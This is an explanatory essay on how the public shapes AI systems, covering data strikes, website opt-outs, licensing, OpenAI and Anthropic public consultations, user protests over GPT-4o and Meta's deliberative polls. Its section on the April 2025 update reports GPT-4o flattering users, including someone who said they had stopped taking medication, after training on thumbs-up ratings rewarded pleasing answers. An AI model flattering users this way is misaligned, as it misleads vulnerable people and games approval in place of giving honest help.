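In *Data Strikes*, the best-known experiment on such strikes, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) trained a recommender system on a million film ratings from 6,040 people, then retrained it without the ratings of randomly chosen "strikers". The strikers could still use the system, but it ranked films for them by average rating because it no longer had data on their tastes.

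When 30% of users went on strike, the system lost about half the benefit of personalisation. With a dataset 20 times as large, a 30% strike removed 37% of the benefit, because the larger dataset contained more people with tastes similar to the strikers'. People who hadn't joined the strike lost 25.4% of the benefit on the small dataset and only 4.2% on the large one, so on a big platform the strikers themselves bear most of the damage.

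A boycott did much more harm than a strike by the same number of people. The researchers measured how many of the films that users had rated four stars or higher appeared near the top of those users' lists. With the fully trained system, 77.4% did. A 30% strike lowered this to 76.7%, while a 30% boycott lowered it to 53.9% because boycotters received no recommendations. Small differences in recommendation quality can be worth a lot of money to a company like Netflix, so the strike's effect on revenue could be larger than the 0.7-point drop suggests.

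When some members of a group withdrew their data, results worsened most for the members who remained. When half the women withdrew their ratings, results worsened about four times as much for the remaining women as for everyone else. For horror fans, the ratio was about seven. These results show the effect from the crofting example in real data, although the losses among similar users were under half a percent in both cases.

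Recruiting enough strikers would be very hard. Quartz calculated that a strike by 30% of Netflix's users would have required about 55 million subscribers to delete their data. In a survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, half of respondents were interested in changing how they used technology to protest against a company, and 30% were already doing so, but they didn't all object to the same company.

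### What language models lose when websites opt out

Language models learn from far more varied material than a film recommender does, so they are harder to deprive of data. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained pairs of models to measure the effect of real refusals. One model in each pair learned from a large collection of educational web pages, and the other from the same collection without any site whose robots.txt file, as of January 2025, refused at least one of a list of AI crawlers.

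Fan and colleagues removed text whose owners had refused its use for AI training, which was 8% of the total. The model trained without it averaged 42.8% on ten standard tests and the model trained with it averaged 42.5%, so the difference was just noise. When they also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

Medicine was an exception. When the researchers put the opted-out medical sites back late in training, scores rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on public health and science claims. Models trained without the opted-out data were also worse at handling facts from tables and at recognising claims altered to mislead them.

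These models had only 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and small models may be unable to learn rare facts even when their training data includes them. Fan and colleagues found some support for this when they tested existing models from one family on factual questions based on New York Times articles. The 0.5-billion-parameter version answered 24.4% correctly, and the 7-billion-parameter version answered 36.4%. A large model could therefore lose more than a small one if the articles were removed from its training data. The experiments also cover only the data that websites had withheld by early 2025.

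### How many websites refuse AI crawlers

Reputable news sites are much more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file fully disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites did.

Young software companies, which mostly want people to find them, are at the other extreme. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) checked 569 startup websites in October 2026. Eighteen (3.2%) blocked a training crawler, three blocked an AI search crawler, and 82% mentioned no AI crawler.

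Among 11,100 of the world's most popular pages, 12.7% tell at least one AI crawler by name to keep out, according to Andrews in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*. The title's larger number includes another 27.2% that tell all crawlers to keep out. The 27.2% is hard to reconcile with *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), which found a rule against all crawlers on fewer than 2% of consistently popular sites. The samples and dates differ, but the gap is so wide that the 12.7% is a safer guide to how many sites have deliberately refused AI. Andrews, who works for the web-scraping company Zyte, also found that sites were much more tolerant of crawlers that might send them visitors. Five sites refused GPTBot for every one that expressly admitted it, compared with two to one for OpenAI's search crawler.

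The number of websites is a poor measure of how much text they contain. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) instead measured the share of tokens in major training collections that came from sites fully refusing at least one leading AI organisation. According to Fan and colleagues, refusals would have removed 5% to 7% of the text in three such collections by April 2024. Losing 7% of the text at random would raise error by about 0.7% under the illustrative formula.

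### Whether crawlers obey

Crawlers vary in how well they obey robots.txt. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Duke University recorded the behaviour of 130 identifiable bots over 40 days. They tried three increasingly strict versions of the file on one busy site, and compliance fell as the rules tightened. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Some apparent violations probably came from other bots using a compliant crawler's name. In a smaller test that the researchers cite, the operators of six of the seven AI crawlers had promised to obey robots.txt, and those crawlers did. ByteDance had made no such promise for the seventh, Bytespider, which ignored the file.

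More recent figures come from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots and so gains if publishers worry about them. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the share in late 2024. Digiday reports that TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 was 30%.

TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page, including requests that developers openly say they will make. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply when ChatGPT fetches a page because a user asked a question, and Perplexity takes the same view of its own page fetcher. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file. PPC Land (2026), which describes these policies, reports that ChatGPT's page fetcher reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. The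 TollBit figures are therefore weak evidence that developers ignore refusals when they collect training data, but they do show that a chatbot can still use a site's pages to answer users after the site has refused to let it train on them.

### What refusing has won

Owners of large archives have mostly won money. In May 2024 News Corp licensed its journalism to OpenAI in a deal that The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued at more than $250 million over five years. Reuters reported that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. These are large sums for the sellers, but the News Corp deal's roughly $50 million a year is about 18 hours of revenue for OpenAI at its spring 2026 rate.

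In the largest settlement, reached in September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. The payment was for the piracy, since the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which doesn't require permission under American copyright law. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it had trained.

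A developer may pay for news even if removing 1,158 news publishers barely changes a model, partly because *u* can be high when *v* is low, and a licence removes the risk of a lawsuit. Developers also want today's articles, which their assistants can look up and quote, so a licence for current news has value even if the same publisher's archive adds nothing to training.

Developers have made some concessions on access by identifying their training crawlers and letting sites refuse them separately. Intermediaries are also developing new ways to pay publishers. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 Cloudflare moved from charging AI companies for each page they crawled towards paying publishers when an AI answer used their content.

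There is very little sign that withholding data has changed how models behave towards users. Publishers have generally asked for payment, credit and visitors instead, and they stop withholding data once they have a licence. People who hope these refusals will make chatbots more honest or less flattering are therefore relying on organisations with other aims.

Withholding data can also hurt the publisher. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land. A small publisher with no prospect of a licence may decide that blocking isn't worth the lost traffic.

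### Can developers manage without the data?

Developers can keep what they collected before a site refused crawlers. Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that many of them use, has pages going back to 2008 and applies a site's rules only at the time of each crawl. Text can also reach developers through other sites that republish it. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a 50-word sequence with New York Times pages. These made up 0.354% of the full collection and still made up 0.267% after the researchers removed all the sites that refused crawlers, largely because other sites had republished the articles.

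Old copies of published material lose value as the world changes. An archive that ends in 2025 can't supply the result of a 2026 election. According to TollBit data in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by bots that look up pages to answer questions rose by around 33%. Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic in figures that Fortune (2026) reported, but their share was shrinking. Publishers can therefore probably bargain better with future articles than with old ones, provided they can keep the bots out.

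Synthetic data, or text generated by models, can also replace some human writing. It works best where a program can check the result. A developer can generate a million algebra problems, keep the solutions that prove correct, and train on those without anybody's permission. But a model cannot generate the minutes of a council meeting it has no information about. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorated when each generation was trained mainly on the previous one's text. Later work by Matthias Gerstgrasser and others found that keeping the original human data in the mix avoided this collapse. That finding helps developers, who already have the old human data, and leaves contributors with bargaining power mainly over new facts and specialised knowledge.

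A developer can also replace a publisher that refuses with another source. If ten newspapers cover the same trial and nine grant licences, the tenth can charge very little. They could all do better by refusing together, but each would then be tempted to make a separate deal. The experiment that removed 1,158 publishers suggests that even if the whole news industry withheld its articles, training might not suffer much, at least for small models. A medical publisher with research that nobody else can supply has more bargaining power than a newspaper and doesn't need other publishers to join it.

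Strikes may also harm people other than the developer. If reputable sites withdraw and misinformation sites don't, the remaining text becomes less reliable. Developers can filter out unreliable sites, so this needn't produce a less truthful model. Still, the weaker resistance to altered facts in Fan and colleagues' experiments is weak evidence that strikes could harm users.

### What chatbot users can withhold

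Conversations are the data that ordinary users control most directly. In Zou's 2026 survey of American users, more than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations. But roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant was trained on these conversations, and people who don't know this can hardly be taking part in a data strike. The oldest users were half as likely to know as the youngest, although concern hardly varied with age.

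Knowing an assistant's training policy predicted protective action better than concern did. Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had used, including temporary chats, deleting history and paying for a more private plan. People who knew their assistant's policy had used 0.34 more measures on average, after adjusting for other differences. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. People who care about privacy may also be more likely to read the policy, so teaching it to everyone might not have the same effect.

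Zou also asked people to choose between imaginary plans with different prices and privacy terms. Their choices implied that avoiding training on their conversations was worth $2.97 a month. They valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and keeping human reviewers out of their chats at $11.20. For highly sensitive tasks, avoiding training was worth $4.35. (People in such experiments don't spend real money, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.)

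At $2.97 a month, a year without training is worth about $36, slightly more than the burden of switching assistants for someone who values that time and trouble at $30. Changing a setting takes a minute and doesn't require leaving. Unlike a data strike against a film recommender, it usually doesn't worsen the results the user gets. But if a developer trains on conversations by default, everyone who doesn't know about the setting continues to contribute data.

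If all the roughly 40% who know the policy opted out, and they were a random sample of users, error on what models learn from the conversations would rise by about 5% under the same illustrative formula. It could rise more on specialised subjects if people such as doctors and lawyers were especially likely to opt out.

### Who gets to refuse

A novelist who owns the rights to a book can refuse a licence or join a lawsuit, but a staff journalist usually can't, because the newspaper owns the articles. Someone who has answered questions on a forum for ten years can't edit its robots.txt file, and the platform negotiates any licence and receives the money. Users of Stack Exchange and Reddit have protested over how those companies treat their contributions.

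Wikipedia volunteers have even less opportunity to withhold their work, since the site's licence lets anyone reuse the text. Vincent and colleagues think that damaging shared resources like Wikipedia would probably do much more harm than good, because so many readers and small organisations depend on them. Improving these resources helps everyone, but large companies may benefit most because they can afford the computing power to train on them.

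Infrastructure companies can withhold far more data than any campaign has. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked training crawlers by default from pages with advertisements on domains that newly join. Cloudflare also announced that customers who block training would, by default, block crawlers that gather pages for both search and training, such as Google's. This puts pressure on Google to use separate crawlers for search and training. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare chose pages with advertisements because their owners evidently want people to see the pages. Site owners can change the default, but people who comment on their pages have no control over it.

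## Public consultation and user complaints

An AI developer can learn how people want its chatbot to discuss abortion only if they say so, either in reply to the developer's questions or in a complaint. It can't learn this from a website that blocks its crawler.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. In each case, the company chose whom to ask and what to show them, its researchers turned the replies into proposed rules, and other staff decided which rules to accept. The replies could affect a model only after the company trained it to follow the accepted rules. OpenAI's 2025 study is the easiest to trace through these steps because the company published its method, its data and some of the proposed rules it rejected.

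### Who OpenAI asked and what it showed them

In May 2023 OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 each, called Democratic Inputs to AI, for experiments in letting the public decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winner, the Meaning Alignment Institute, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about the values they wanted ChatGPT to apply to divisive questions, such as a request for advice about an abortion. Participants then judged which of one another's values were wiser, and 89% felt the process had represented them well.

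OpenAI said from the start that the experiments were not intended to be binding. In January 2024 it announced their most lasting result, a new team to collect public views and build them into its models.

This work led to a study described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They could explain their choices in their own language but had to read English, which excluded anyone who uses ChatGPT only in another language.

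Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 invented requests and explained the rankings. Participants didn't read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In one request, a user asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

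People can judge cases like these more easily than a long document, but whoever picks the cases also picks the topics. OpenAI built the requests around a dozen parts of the Spec that it considered open to dispute, including those on fairness, uncertainty, erotica and political manipulation. Respondents could not use the survey to object to advertising, a military contract or the retirement of a favourite model.

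### How rankings became proposed rules

OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same four responses by how well they fit the document. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, as it did in a follow-up study, the model and a typical participant put about five of the six possible pairs in the same order, compared with an average of three for random rankings.

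This agreement doesn't mean that people approve of 80% of the Spec. The ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so it might have ranked the responses much as people do even without the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced the results. Giving the same model an altered Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the text.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about what the model may say on politics, sex and violence, and how freely it may criticise pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

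OpenAI tried two ways of turning these gaps into rules. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted amendments and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed, but no researcher could read explanations from a million participants.

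Nobody took the finished proposals back to the participants. If the resulting rule misstated a person's reason for ranking one answer about a politician above another, that person had no chance to correct it.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) examines another part of the data, in which participants rated or wrote criteria for a good response. Many criteria conflicted. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another called for the Islamic context. The researchers reduced the criteria to at most four compatible ones per request, and admit that this often favours the dominant views among participants.

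In a version that kept all the criteria, people's own suggestions usually started at a disadvantage. The researchers didn't show a suggestion to anyone else, so only the person who made it rated it. A criterion's weight grew with the fourth root of its number of raters, so one with 16 raters counted twice as much as one with a single rater if their average ratings were equal.

Hitzig and colleagues then tested the criteria on new responses, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When the criteria favoured one response over another, an individual participant agreed a little over 60% of the time, and the combined ranking of all participants agreed about 75% of the time. Rules made this way therefore reflect the group's preferences better than those of any particular member, which is a problem when the rules set a default for everyone.

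### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI distinguished clarifications of the Spec's existing intent from changes of principle. It also warned that it would be less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec. Its reviewers weighed each proposal against safety policy, practical limits and product changes already under way.

Three outcomes are clear. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, quotes the adopted change and gives the reasons for the other two decisions. The last column comes from the version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published two months later.

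| What many participants wanted | Decision in August 2025 | Spec of 27 October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political content for a general audience, whatever the topic | Adopted as a clarification | Permits it, in almost exactly the adopted wording |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused because of the risk of targeting on a huge scale | Forbids it under a rule that no user can override |
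| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and product work | Forbids it in most contexts, but mentions work on a "grown-up mode" |

The adopted change was small. The Spec already permitted persuasive political writing for a general audience, and the new sentence clarified that this applied to any politician, party or campaign. The participants also supported erotica, which OpenAI already intended to offer. Users had been asking for it since the first Spec in May 2024. In October 2025 Altman promised it to verified adults by December, but the company then postponed it.

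Two other passages in the October text match what participants wanted, though the survey may not have prompted either. In one, the model writes a paragraph against conversion therapy without treating this as an attack on a religion. In the other, someone who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope, and the model responds to the risk of suicide. OpenAI also consulted more than 170 mental-health experts that year and faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, so it had other reasons to strengthen its rules on self-harm.

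The October 2026 revision reworded and moved much of the Spec, which makes individual sentences harder to track between versions. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the red-line principles unchanged. In the 2025 version, these principles included a promise not to allow targeted manipulation, so the refusal of tailored political content very probably stands. The broad permission for political writing probably remains too, since Mowshowitz found the two versions much alike in practice.

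The public seems to have had little to do with the new structure of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the structure by the need for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for comments on the new version after publishing it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the revision also removed most of the detailed rules on style so that models could follow each user's taste. This is a sensible way to handle some disagreements, because some users can get blunt answers while others get gentle ones. It won't settle a dispute about political manipulation, because the person choosing the setting isn't the one at risk.

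A model may not yet follow a new sentence in the Spec, because its training can lag behind the document. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. These tests can show whether a model follows the political rule, but OpenAI has published no test of whether the people who asked for that rule would be satisfied with the model's answers.

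### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a public consultation called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic supplied some initial statements and removed duplicates and irrelevant or hateful contributions, but it had much less control over the topics than OpenAI later did.

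Polis sorts voters into groups with similar voting records. There were two here, and they agreed on most statements. To choose among the statements, the researchers used a score that multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

score = *p*₁ · *p*₂

A statement supported by 95% of a large group and 30% of a small one scores 0.29, while a statement supported by 75% of both groups scores 0.56 and wins. If the large group contains four-fifths of the voters, a simple count would put the first statement ahead, by 82% to 75%. The formula therefore protects minorities from rules that most of them dislike. It also removes the questions that divide people. For example, participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the final list took no side.

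The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as 75 principles. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless, and they expressed similar political views. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories of a standard test of social stereotypes, including age, race and disability. So using the public's rules did not make the model measurably worse on any of these tests. But if half the ideas can change with so little effect on behaviour, this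 training method may not have been very sensitive to the constitution's content.

Neither small model became a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's actual constitution. This is a modest result for 38,252 votes, but it is the clearest case of members of the public adding something to a developer's rules that the company had not already included.

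In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles, including that one, with a long document that explains its reasoning. This time Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Its announcement mentions no survey or vote, and it plans to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions. The format may be part of the reason, since people can vote more easily on 75 one-line principles than on a long essay. Anthropic also wrote the new constitution mainly for Claude to learn from, whereas OpenAI describes people as the Spec's main readers.

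### Does consultation ratify what companies already want?

Critics of corporate consultation suspect that companies ask questions whose answers they expect to like, accept the convenient answers and advertise the result as democratic. OpenAI's record fits this suspicion fairly well. The company chose the cases, adopted a clarification, refused the proposal that conflicted with its policy and deferred one it already favoured.

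The best reply is that a company should sometimes refuse to follow the majority. Participants judged each response by itself, without considering what would happen if millions of people could order personalised propaganda. Many of the people it would target were not in the survey. If OpenAI had followed the majority, it would have given users something they wanted to other people's detriment. High agreement isn't suspicious in itself, since OpenAI had been reading public feedback for over a year and presumably tried to write a Spec that most people could accept.

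This reply justifies the refusal, but it doesn't show that the survey influenced anything. To show that, we would need to know what OpenAI would have done without the survey. Reviewers considered the proposals alongside changes already in progress, so even an honest reviewer might struggle to say which changes the public caused. OpenAI could make this fairly easy to find out by publishing its planned changes before it surveys anyone, and then publishing what it altered afterwards.

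On the evidence so far, the charge is mostly right about results. Consultation has produced one new principle at Anthropic and mostly clearer wording at OpenAI, and neither company had to give up much. The charge is less fair about motives, because a company that only wanted applause had no need to publish the data or admit that it had turned down a popular request. Outsiders can now cite OpenAI's own survey against it.

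### The flattering update of April 2025

Users can complain about problems that a company hasn't asked about. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon posted examples of the model's extravagant flattery, including praise for a ridiculous business idea and congratulations to someone who claimed to have stopped taking their medication.

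Altman admitted on 27 April that the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. People tend to press thumbs-up when an answer pleases them, and the new signal weakened another that had limited flattery. Users' ratings had thus helped to produce the behaviour that users then complained about, which suggests that developers need more than additional feedback.

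OpenAI was also warned before the release by some expert testers, who felt that the model was slightly off. It released the model anyway because the results of its standard tests and of a trial with a small share of users looked good. Afterwards it promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a release even when the measurements looked good, and to explore more democratic ways of collecting feedback on ChatGPT's defaults. It published the collective alignment study four months later.

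OpenAI's Model Spec helped the people who complained, because it is easier to win a complaint that a company has broken its own rule than a complaint about the rule itself. The Spec already told models not to be sycophantic, so OpenAI could hardly defend the new behaviour as intended. OpenAI says it publishes the Spec so that readers can tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

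On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many people were furious. Some had built their work around the old model, and others missed its warmth and described the change as losing a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleagues took questions on Reddit, many of them about GPT-4o. Altman agreed to bring it back for paying subscribers. Within a week they all had it in their menus again, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

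Research on social media gives some idea of who was protesting. In 2025, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members for people with AI companions. Some members described grief when an update changed their companion's personality. Even if every member had protested, they would have made up about 0.004% of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users that August. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found both practical dependence and emotional attachment. Lai concluded that the sudden loss of choice had turned private disappointment into a collective protest about users' rights.

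Neither study can establish how many users minded, because those who were indifferent had little reason to post about the change and those who preferred GPT-5 had nothing to campaign for. The timing is more informative, because OpenAI gave way within about a day, long before most monthly subscriptions came up for renewal. At most, it was responding to a forecast of cancellations.

The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users two weeks' notice after promising plenty. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used their feedback to give newer models a warmer manner and more personality settings. Thousands of people protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

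The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was, because people on free accounts couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users was 2% of those who could choose it. With several hundred million people using ChatGPT daily, 0.1% would also have been several hundred thousand people.

### Did reasons or the fear of cancellations win?

In April, the reasons users gave for their complaints seem to have mattered most. Users in OpenAI's trial had seemed to like the flattering version, so a company that watched only its usage figures would have kept it. Public ridicule probably hurried the decision to withdraw it, but OpenAI could also see from the screenshots exactly what was wrong, which it could not have learned by counting departing users.

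The August case seems different because OpenAI first restored GPT-4o only to paying users. The protesters explained themselves well, but free users who had lost the same companion had just as good a claim, so those reasons alone probably did not persuade the company. Many of the protesters also said they would cancel their subscriptions. The cost of running GPT-4o was another reason to limit it to subscribers.

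The second protest, in February 2026, failed even though people gave much the same reasons as they had the previous August. By then far fewer people were using the model. If 500,000 subscribers had each been paying $20 a month and all of them had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $10 million a month, or about 0.5% of its revenue that spring. Most would probably have stayed. This fits the view that the number of likely cancellations decided the outcome both times.

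By February, OpenAI could also offer warmer replacements, and it was facing lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions and suicide. Keeping the model had therefore become more costly just as fewer customers wanted it. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it suggests that a detailed, heartfelt complaint isn't enough when the company has a strong reason to refuse.

User complaints also give more influence to people who use a product heavily and write about it online. The users whom GPT-4o harmed most were poorly placed to organise against it, and some of them loved it.

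### Turning complaints into evidence

A user who gets a bad answer usually can't tell whether it was a fluke. The company may be able to find out, but it has little reason to tell anybody. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), Jessica Dai, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed letting anyone who uses a particular AI system report an experience that seemed wrong. The organisers would combine the reports over time to look for patterns. Drug regulators have long collected reports of suspected side effects from patients and doctors in a similar way, because a trial with a few thousand people can miss a rare reaction.

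A user complaint scheme lets people raise problems that the developer never thought to ask about in a survey. It can also pick up problems that a Reddit protest might miss because the people affected don't know one another and have no shared campaign. Complaints also cover the product as people encounter it, including the monitoring and policy enforcement around the model.

User complaints are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many bad experiences go unreported. A group's reports per person equal the share of its members the model fails multiplied by the share of those people who file a report. If Welsh speakers are 5% of users and file 15% of the reports, they report about 3.4 times as often per person as everyone else. The model may be failing them 3.4 times as often, but if they are also twice as willing to report a failure, it is failing them only 1.7 times as often.

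In a related paper, Dai and colleagues worked out when reports can reveal a real difference between groups even when groups report at different rates. Their method checks the evidence as each report arrives and raises an alarm once a group is over-represented by more than differences in reporting could plausibly explain. Applied to reports of side effects from COVID-19 vaccines, it identified the known risk of heart inflammation in young men. To use it on a chatbot, the organisers would need to know roughly who the users are, and developers hold most of that information.

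Someone must also be able to act on what users report. If the developer runs the reporting scheme, it can ignore the results or keep them private. An independent body could publish its findings, but it would need the developer to supply data and, unless it had legal powers, to agree to fix any problems. People who have never used the product could also flood the body with false reports, as happens with app reviews.

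Flattery would be especially hard to catch through user complaints. Someone whose chatbot praises their decision to stop taking medication may give the answer a thumbs-up. Their sister or doctor is more likely to see the problem, so a reporting scheme would need to accept complaints from people who have never used the model.

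## Deliberative assemblies on how AI should behave

Members of a deliberative assembly get time to learn about an issue and discuss it before they answer, whereas someone who answers a consultation alone may never have thought about the question before.

AI companies have mostly used the deliberative poll, a form of assembly in which a random sample of people answer a survey before and after a briefing and moderated discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988 and now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran all the AI polls described here. Members of other assemblies, such as Ireland's, meet over several months and vote on joint recommendations. Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree on anything, and the result is their answers to the second survey.

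### From the first survey to the second

Meta, which owns Facebook and makes the Meta AI chatbot, calls its deliberative polls Community Forums. Its forum on generative AI took place over a weekend in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked.

The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a third said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of those interested and kept 1,502 others as a control group. 1,545 people attended, which was 39% of those invited and 9% of those interviewed.

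The selection was only partly random. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, and those who agree to spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably unusually interested in them. YouGov weighted the results to match each country's population by age, gender and education, but that doesn't correct for interest. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, yet about 60% of the Americans had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In July of that year, the Pew Research Center had found that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT.

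Participants received written and video briefings, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. They then alternated between small video discussions and larger sessions in which experts answered questions the groups had agreed on. According to Meta, groups in its forums have eight to ten people. Software moderated the small discussions by managing the speaking queue, prompting quiet people to talk and stepping in when somebody was rude.

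The control group was given both surveys but did not attend the event. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 40% to 52% among participants and from 40% to 44% among controls, perhaps because of something in the news. The event then accounts for 8 of the participants' 12 points. This comparison is imperfect because 74% of the control group completed the second survey, but only 39% of the people invited to the event came. Those who came may have been unusually open to changing their minds. A control group also can't show whether the briefing was fair, since a slanted briefing would change only the participants' views.

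### What discussion adds to a survey, and what it costs

The most obvious benefit is that fewer people answer "don't know". The share of the Americans with no opinion on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside that role fell from 23.5% before the 2023 forum to 12.9% afterwards. Discussion can also create a majority. In Spain, support for making chatbots human-like rose from 37.7% to 53.7%, although it hardly changed in the other three countries.

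Deliberation can raise support for a proposal without changing the views of people who already had one. In November 2025 Meta held a forum on AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. Among its 319 American participants, the share who wanted governments to decide how people use such glasses in public rose from 31.6% to 38.9%, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). But the share with no opinion fell by about the same amount, and the average rating on a ten-point scale barely changed, so the discussion seems mainly to have helped undecided people make up their minds.

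Deliberation costs more than a survey. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, first in Birmingham and then online, cost about £520,000 for 108 members, or roughly £4,800 each. An online poll should be much cheaper per person because nobody has to travel or stay in a hotel. For a company in a hurry, the time deliberation takes matters more than the expense. Meta announced its first AI forum in June 2023, held it in October and released the results the following April, while an ordinary online survey takes a few days.

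### What people told Meta

The table gives some of the 2023 results.

| Proposal | Country | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remind users with every answer that they are talking to a bot | United States | 33.6% | 19% |
| Use past conversations without telling the user | United States | 43.7% | 34.0% |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can see and delete them | United States | 67.3% | 78.0% |
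| Use the user's online activity to personalise answers | Germany | 32.6% | 32.1% |
| The same | Brazil | 69.6% | 65.0% |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | United States | 67.6% | 72.8% |

People in all four countries generally wanted companies to tell users what a chatbot was doing and give them control over it. Meta's summary overstated how much participants changed their minds. Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that participants' perspectives had changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. That number matches the largest gain on a quiz about AI, which was for knowing what it means when a chatbot hallucinates. The largest shift in any country on any proposal was about 16 points. Broxmeyer also wrote that agreement with using past conversations rose as long as people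 were informed, but it rose only in Spain and the United States and fell slightly in Brazil and Germany.

Some of the answers conflict. After deliberating, 78.2% of the Brazilian participants wanted chatbots to avoid romance, but 63.7% said users should be free to interact with them in any lawful way. At least 42% must have agreed with both. A company could honestly quote the first result to defend prohibiting chatbot romance or the second to defend allowing it, and a deliberative poll doesn't require participants to choose between the two.

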